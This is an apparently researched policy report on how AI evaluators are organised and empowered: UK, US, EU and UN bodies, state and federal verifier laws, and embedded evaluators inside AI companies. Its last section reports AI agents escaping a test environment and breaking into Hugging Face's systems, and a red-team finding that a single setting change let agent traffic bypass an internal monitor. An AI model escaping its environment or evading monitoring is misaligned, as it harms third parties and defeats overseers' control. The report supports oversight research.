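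The British government set up its institute in November 2023, within months of deciding to have one and without needing legislation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of funding at the current rate.

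*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and with attracting good technical people for less than industry pay. Several other national institutes now use part of its infrastructure, the free testing software Inspect.

AISI has no legal personality, though, so it legally owns none of this. It differs from the statutory boards in how much its host gives it, which the host could reduce next year.

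The more important difference from Britain's prison monitors is that AISI has no legal right of access, so it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that companies usually grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. If AISI finds something alarming, the company may fix it or release the model anyway.

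The law also sets no deadline for the institute to publish its findings. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. They told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it was online the next day.

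The letter came out faster than the borders inspector's reports do, but Burnham wanted it published because he was using it to argue for an international agreement on AI. If he had preferred to keep it private, the institute would have had no deadline to point to, whereas the borders inspector has a promise of publication within eight weeks, even though that promise has been broken.

### Seventeen days without new American models

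In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

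Anthropic had already kept one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute, saying only a set of US organisations could use it. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, but pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Access returned after 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government. These included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

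The companies could in theory have refused the White House's request. But earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic therefore had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. British ministers had no comparable power over either company.

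A British law requiring access to models would help when a company is merely reluctant, but it might not have helped here. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and the American government has far more power over them. If a company did not offer a model in Britain, the law might not even apply.

### The American center

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

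Like AISI, CAISI has no legal power over developers, but it is also short of money and stable leadership. A new director took over in April 2026 and left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, ABC News reports. The description "plenty of resources but no power" therefore fits the British institute much better than the American one.

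The center tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Hatheway accepts that the center's security tests may be rigorous, but doubts its independence because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

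It needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of downloadable models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In such cases, an evaluator's freedom depends mainly on its skill, its computers and whether its superiors let it publish.

That last condition has become a problem. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. The center did join the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Such guidance is useful to developers, but a hospital or a bank can't use it to determine whether a particular company's model is safe to use.

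### The new posts in Washington

In autumn 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Gizmodo reported in October that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, and the President's science advisers are preparing a report on risks.

None of this is known to have given CAISI any power over developers. So far, the main effect seems to be a change in whom it answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

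There is little evidence of interference. Both sources are anonymous, and neither described anyone altering a finding. The center had also stopped publishing its evaluations before the Force existed, so the Force cannot be the original reason it stopped. Still, an informal reporting line is worse than a formal one in at least one respect, because outsiders may never learn what the White House asked for. If a statute required the center to send its drafts to the White House, they could ask for the drafts and the replies.

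### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the developers of these models, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules against them since 2 August 2026.

Under article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk (one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole), article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or to its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses access can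 be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither AISI nor CAISI has comparable authority, but the Office needs people who can use it. Its staff of more than 125 in 2025 also handled research funding and industrial policy, and the safety unit was one of several. That year the Commission offered contractors about €9 million to help build tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Hiring contractors is a sensible way to start, but if the Office cannot check their work, it will have to trust what they say a model can do.

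A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Office. The panel is much more like the statutory boards. The law sets its task, but the Commission selects its members and the Office provides its secretariat. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission then decides whether to use its powers. To get a developer's documents, the panel must ask the Commission to request them.

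The Commission's powers also have gaps. They cover only models placed on the EU market, so Claude Mythos 5.1 would probably have been out of reach while only American organisations could use it. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington and promotes Europe's own AI industry, which gives it reasons to hesitate before ordering an American company to withdraw a product. Enforcement began only four months ago, so it is too early to say how much the Commission will hesitate.

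### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The panel reviews existing research rather than testing models, and produces an annual report meant to inform policy without recommending any. UN officials support its work. It has no right to see anything a company keeps private, so it will have little to review if a developer publishes little about a dangerous capability.

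It has one protection that AISI and CAISI lack: no single government can rename it, change its task or dismiss its members, because any of these would take a decision by the Assembly. However, the United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against its membership and is free to ignore its reports.

### Changing the name and the remit

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would gain a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. Ministers informed Parliament in a written statement ten days later. The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee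 that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. They may be right that little changed in the institute's day-to-day work, but a minister had ruled out a subject, bias, before anyone tested it. AISI is no longer responsible for finding out whether a widely used model treats women's job applications less favourably than men's. Kyle replied that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through a programme that supports ways to reduce it, though that is different from testing frontier models for bias.

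The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of its AI in public services. A separate government unit was responsible for the agreement, and nothing suggests that it affected any test. But the agreement meant that the minister who could tell AISI what to examine was also seeking help from a company that AISI examines.

When Burnham took office in July 2026, he abolished Kyle's old department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, which brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Four months later, the web page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell,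 2026) still described the institute as part of the abolished department.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the name of the original AI Safety Institute and made the center the industry's main contact in government. He also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is closer to advocacy than evaluation. In 2026 an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the center got its third name in three years. The order exempts statutory documents, so a name fixed by Congress would presumably have survived.

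Kyle and Lutnick could make their changes by announcing them, whereas a minister in Western Australia who wanted to stop the Environmental Protection Authority from considering a whole class of harm would probably have to ask Parliament to amend the Act. Elected ministers are entitled to set priorities for a body they fund, and criminal misuse of AI is a reasonable one. Kyle also put his instructions in a public letter, which is more than ministers often do.

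### Should they have a statute?

In November 2024 Kyle promised to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body. No bill to do either had appeared by December 2026. A Commons committee has since called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee's list of ten weaknesses includes the lack of statutory powers to access models.

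The committee proposes a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable. So far this is only a recommendation. The government's own plans of October 2026 go no further than exploring changes to a cybersecurity bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

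In 2024, committees in both houses of the US Congress approved bills that would have given the American center (CAISI), or one much like it, a basis in law, but neither bill passed before that Congress ended. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and the White House was reviewing a similar idea. Such a body would be another evaluator and would leave CAISI's position unsettled, though the Commerce Department may get a role in licensing private evaluators.

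Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, but that it is not yet clear what legislation they will attempt. President Trump could still veto a bill he disliked.

There is a respectable case for leaving the institutes as they are, partly because legislation is slow. Britain had a working institute within months, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026. A 2023 statute that listed the risks to test might well have omitted some that matter now. This is a good reason to keep a statute short but not much of a reason to have none, since the British institute already exists and would keep working while Parliament debated.

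Another argument is that AISI depends on companies' trust. De Zoete attributes AISI's early access to "trusted relationships", and a developer may well show an unfinished model more willingly to an adviser than to an official who can fine it. A developer under compulsion might hand over only what the law requires and explain nothing. The events of September 2026 showed that trust can fail for reasons unrelated to either side's behaviour, but they are not evidence that compulsion would produce better cooperation.

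The committee's separate regulator would partly address this worry, because AISI itself would not punish anyone. But if AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator, developers would treat the two as one organisation. A bill would need to specify which findings AISI must pass on. For example, it could limit the duty to serious dangers that a developer has failed to fix, and let AISI and the developer discuss ordinary technical problems in private.

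Supporters of informality also argue that it makes recruitment easier. AISI has hired people whom government rarely attracts, and a new public body with rigid grades and pay scales might not. But Britain's grant-funded bodies employ their own staff, and Parliament could pass a statute that lets an independent institute set its own pay. Hogarth's warning suggests that the present arrangement also has a drawback for recruits, who cannot know which department will employ them in two years or what a minister will want them to stop studying.

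## How do new laws and bills on licensed AI evaluators divide authority?

Several American legislators would leave much of the testing of AI systems to private firms, which they call independent verification organizations (IVOs), rather than to institutes inside government departments. The government would decide which firms are competent, and AI companies would hire one of them, either by choice or because the law requires it. A regulator would then decide what to do about the result. The arrangement resembles financial auditing, in which a company picks and pays an auditor that a regulator has approved.

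*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a finding by an independent verification organization (IVO) should cover only the version and use of a system that the IVO examined, so an updated model would need a new assessment.

California's Senate Bill 813, which is already law, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, divide the authority quite differently.

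| Piece of authority | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | A state agency sets criteria for verifiers, who propose their own methods | Congress sets a general standard, the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements, and verifiers propose their own methods |
| Choosing the verifier | The company, if it wants one | The company, from the licensed firms |
| Obtaining access | The verifier negotiates it | The verifier has a legal right to it |
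| Reaching the finding | The verifier | The verifier |
| Enforcing it | Nobody | Federal and some state attorneys general may sue, and the Commerce Secretary may act in an emergency |
| Revoking the licence | The state agency | The Commerce Department |

### California, Connecticut and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) and the procedures for suspending one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency could meet that deadline without designating any IVOs.

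An applicant must show that it is competent and describe the benchmarks and methods it would use. It may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the applicant is free from that company's control. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help write the criteria.

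SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it gives IVOs no right of access to developers' information. If a developer withholds its safety records, the IVO can only say that it could not complete the work, or withdraw. If the developer ignores a finding, no one is required to act, and the state may never learn of it. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings.

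Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. Under the 2025 version, according to a California Senate analysis, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies whose plans ensured acceptable mitigation of risks from the models they certified. A later California Assembly analysis describes a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final version includes neither approach. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary, flexible framework and the first such law in the nation, though Connecticut had approved a pilot four months earlier.

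A voluntary assessment may still help a company that expects to be in court. Under SB 813, if someone claims that an AI system harmed them, evidence that the system was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. A hospital's software supplier might pay for an audit for that reason alone, but it might also avoid one it expected to fail, since an injured patient's lawyers would presumably ask for the report.

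Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029. The registry will help customers find out who an auditor is, but it does not give auditors any power over developers.

Connecticut's pilot, part of a broad bill passed in May 2026, is also voluntary for companies. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company whose system passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Here too, a developer that refuses access loses only that potential benefit. Two other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio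 bill would create a voluntary licence and let each verifier choose which risks to assess.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit on catastrophic risk every year from 2028. No agency licenses the auditors, but they must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The developer presumably decides initially which firms qualify. A developer that denies its auditor access will struggle to produce the required audit, which gives an Illinois auditor more leverage than a Californian one. It is less clear whether developers must act on the auditor's recommendations. Kalkar and colleagues describe a duty to undergo the audit but mention no duty to fix the problems it finds.

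### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill grew out of a draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released in June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have made the federal AI testing center, then called CAISI, responsible for certifying the verifiers. The July bill gives that job to a new official in the Commerce Department.

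The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an independent audit every year |
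| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO |

A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies.

In the yearly audit, an auditor who needs no licence checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The IVO judges whether the framework, and everything else the developer does about catastrophic risk, is good enough. It decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Its work also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

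A developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risks until its expected benefits outweigh them. This is hard for a testing firm to judge, because the firm may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power grid but has no particular expertise in how much good it will do for medicine. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the model meets the standard. The Commerce Department can reduce such disagreement by setting minimum requirements, but verifiers will have much of the design authority.

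A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its methods, staff and subcontractors, and the Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry. Regulations would require the applicant to report its funding sources and audit its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. On paper, this is stricter than California's independence rule, which concerns only the company under assessment. But only AI companies would be required to hire verifiers, so the Under Secretary would have to decide what independence from the industry means for a firm that depends on its fees.

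The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if, for example, the verifier loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers an incentive to document the problems they find.

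Losing its licence is also nearly the only penalty an IVO faces. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would dare to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars of damage without some protection, but under this standard an IVO that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing.

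*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions section creates the licensing office. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and could presumably dismiss them at will, since the bill does not mention removal. The bill allows fees to cover registering developers but provides no money for licensing verifiers. The official who decides which evaluators are independent would therefore depend on the department for staff and funds.

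### If a developer refuses access

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else the assessment reasonably needs. If the developer refuses, the IVO must describe the gap in its report and may refer the matter to the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of any states that have opted in. The attorneys general may then sue for a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

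Nobody is required to sue, but the states' involvement is valuable because an administration friendly to a company could not quietly let the matter drop. A year of refusal could cost $365 million for one violation. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI could afford that, so the threat of a court order probably matters more.

Partial refusals are more likely. The developer may impose security rules on the IVO if they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect the developer's secrets. Suppose the developer lets the IVO read a million lines of safety logs on a screen in a locked room but forbids copying. The IVO thinks this makes analysis impossible, but the developer considers it ordinary caution. Under the bill, they would have to wait for an attorney general to sue and a judge to decide, and the developer may have released its next model by then.

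Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority whose rulings on access would bind both sides. They would also let a verifier issue a formal finding of insufficient evidence, so that a company could not improve its result by hiding evidence. Both ideas seem sound, and the second needs no new institution. A right of access to one organisation is of little use if another holds the records. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data and failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely information.

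### If a developer ignores a finding

The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold it the way the Home Office withheld its inspector's reports. Within 14 days the developer must describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publish the report with any sensitive passages removed. If officials think the developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary can review the deletions.

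Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's test computers are poorly isolated from the internet and recommends cutting the connection. The developer replies that it will leave them as they are, the verifier records that this is inadequate, and both statements reach the Under Secretary on time. The developer has then probably met its obligations under section 5, which requires it to answer recommendations but does not expressly require it to carry them out. British ministers have a similar duty to respond to the Climate Change Committee.

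The Under Secretary could go further by regulation, because the bill calls for rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Section 5 sets daily fines for failing to hire a verifier, grant access, answer findings or publish reports, but not for breaking the corrective-action rules, so a court might have to decide how the government can enforce them.

The government has a stronger case if the developer has broken a promise. Section 4 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so an attorney general could sue if a developer's framework said that test computers would be offline and they were not. This gives companies a reason to promise as little as the minimum requirements allow.

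If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

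The Secretary does not have to act. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from ad hoc bans, but it leaves a verifier that has warned of a risk with no other federal recourse if the Secretary disagrees.

The bill's supporters disagree about whether the government should be able to step in sooner. The newsletter Policy Gradients approves of having Commerce set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, wants the government to have tools to make companies close gaps earlier. Fathom seems right. The bill is weakest when safeguards are inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent, and verifiers will probably find that situation far more often than an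 imminent catastrophe. The bill could, for instance, let the Under Secretary order a specific repair after a hearing, without suspending the model.

### State law and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the targets as California's and New York's frontier safety laws and Illinois's SB 315. SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot would probably be unaffected, because they don't require developers to do anything. The limit on state law has no expiry date, whereas a similar limit in the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

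Illinois would therefore lose its compulsory audit. The federal audit could start sooner, since large developers would need their first one within a year of the bill becoming law. The IVO assessments would take longer because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the day the first available verifier gets its licence. If the department never licensed a verifier, the duty to be assessed would never begin, but the states would already have lost the power to impose duties of their own.

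The bill went mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, as part of a larger package. If the bill has not passed both houses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), called the bill the strongest federal regulation of the industry yet and doubted that Congress would pass it without weakening it.

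### Review by an agency or an industry body

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who helps lead the House's work on AI, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. He has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X.

An agency could solve the problem of ignored findings because it would both review models and enforce its conclusions. A company that needed approval before releasing a model would gain nothing by refusing access. But if the review were compulsory and the conclusion only advisory, the agency would be like the reactor safeguards committee, whose objections the nuclear regulator can overrule. An agency would also need far more people than the federal testing center has. Private evaluators could hire faster and pay more, but the government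 would have less control over who did the work.

The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed would follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally belong to FINRA, which writes rules, inspects its members, and fines or expels violators. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals.

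FINRA has strong powers to get access to records. A broker who refuses its request for them can lose the right to work in the industry, and FINRA can impose that penalty without asking an attorney general to sue. It has this power because the law requires membership. An AI body that companies could leave would not have the same power over them. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision.

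FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one without much damage to its budget. A body for the largest AI developers might have five members. Each would supply a large share of its income, and together they would supply most of the industry's knowledge. Expelling one could also remove a product that millions of people use. Such a body would probably be easier on its members than FINRA is on a small brokerage.

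### Too few verifiers, and clients who choose them

All the licensing plans depend on having enough good verifiers, and there are few. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with frontier companies' own staff and contractors. People who have worked together tend to worry about the same risks and may all overlook others.

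Job moves among California's policy advisers show how small the field is. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a multi-author report on the state's frontier AI law, urges California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. By the time it was published in November, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and a member of its advisory group had moved to OpenAI.

The newsletter that reported Gottheimer's views warns that a shortage of assessors could effectively ban companies that cannot get an appointment. It acknowledges that the sponsors anticipated the problem. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. Verifiers could also hire specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for the subcontractors' work.

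These measures are sensible, but a yearly report does not increase the number of trained people. The timetable is also awkward, because licensing a single verifier, even one with room for only one client, would give every very large developer a year to find a verifier, and there might not be enough for all of them. The Under Secretary would be under pressure to license weak applicants, and later to let bad ones keep their licences.

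Fathom argues that competition between verifiers will improve their methods and that the threat of revocation will keep them honest. Competition rewards better methods if developers want to learn about their own weaknesses. But the FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their verifiers, and a developer that mainly wants a clean report would not choose one for its better methods. Only about five developers would have to hire a verifier, so a verifier may have only one client, and the bill sets no minimum term for its engagement.

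The sponsors' answer is the text's independence test for a licence, its ban on misleading reports, and its provision for sending reports to the government and the client at the same time. A simple addition that would help is for AI developers to disclose when they replace a verifier and whether they recently disagreed with the old one, as American public companies must when they change auditors. Paying verifiers without making them dependent on the companies they assess is a separate problem.

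### Only catastrophes

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would look only for catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. If a model unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants, the bill would not apply.

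Kalkar and colleagues think this is a mistake. They argue that the need for an assessment depends more on the use than on the model, so the same model might need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts e-mails. They also note that a draft bill from Anthropic used a similar definition of catastrophe, and argue that the focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda. They fear that a generation of evaluators will be trained with this money to answer developers' questions, while hospitals and employers, who buy most of the systems, learn little about how those systems behave in use.

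Obernolte defends the bill's narrow scope in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying the bill concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models and would protect Americans from catastrophe while giving developers clear rules. His co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, says not every developer needs the same regulation. The bill leaves states free to regulate how businesses use AI, including through civil rights and consumer law.

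On balance, the sponsors have the better case for a first compulsory scheme. Qualified verifiers are scarce, and it makes sense to send them first where a mistake could kill people. A company's support for a threshold is not a reason to reject it. But Kalkar and colleagues are right that a model's users often cannot assess it without information that only its developer holds. A state that wants hospitals to test their diagnostic software may find that they cannot, and the FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to help them.

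## Can evaluators who depend on AI companies be made independent?

The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right to see an AI company's records, but Congress has not passed it. For now, American AI companies mostly decide whether outsiders may examine their internal systems. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. These evaluators can learn much more than someone who tests a model over the internet, but they work in the company's offices, on its laptops, and only for as long as it allows.

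### Two trials before the agreements

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials. In one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The software watched only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitor ignored it. An outsider without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed this.

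The second trial followed an accident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. The investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

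OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their drafting and editing had been influenced by the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

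This is unusually good evidence of how dependence works, because the evaluators volunteered it even though it is unflattering. OpenAI did not need to threaten them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, hears much the same from other evaluators, who tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

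### What the companies promised and what they signed

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside review team ongoing access to the company, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised employee-level access too. Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but has no rules on how the reviews should work.

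The table shows the main arrangements. The last column assumes that a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement or decline to renew it.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the evaluator may see | Who approves publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Probably METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic or METR |
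| Anthropic and Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Under negotiation in October | Under negotiation in October | Either company |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic | Unclear | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic or SecureBio |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed models, records and staff | The assessors, subject to redactions and other limits | OpenAI or the assessor |
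| Auditor under the White House Accord | Each company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Each company |

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR has six people in it.

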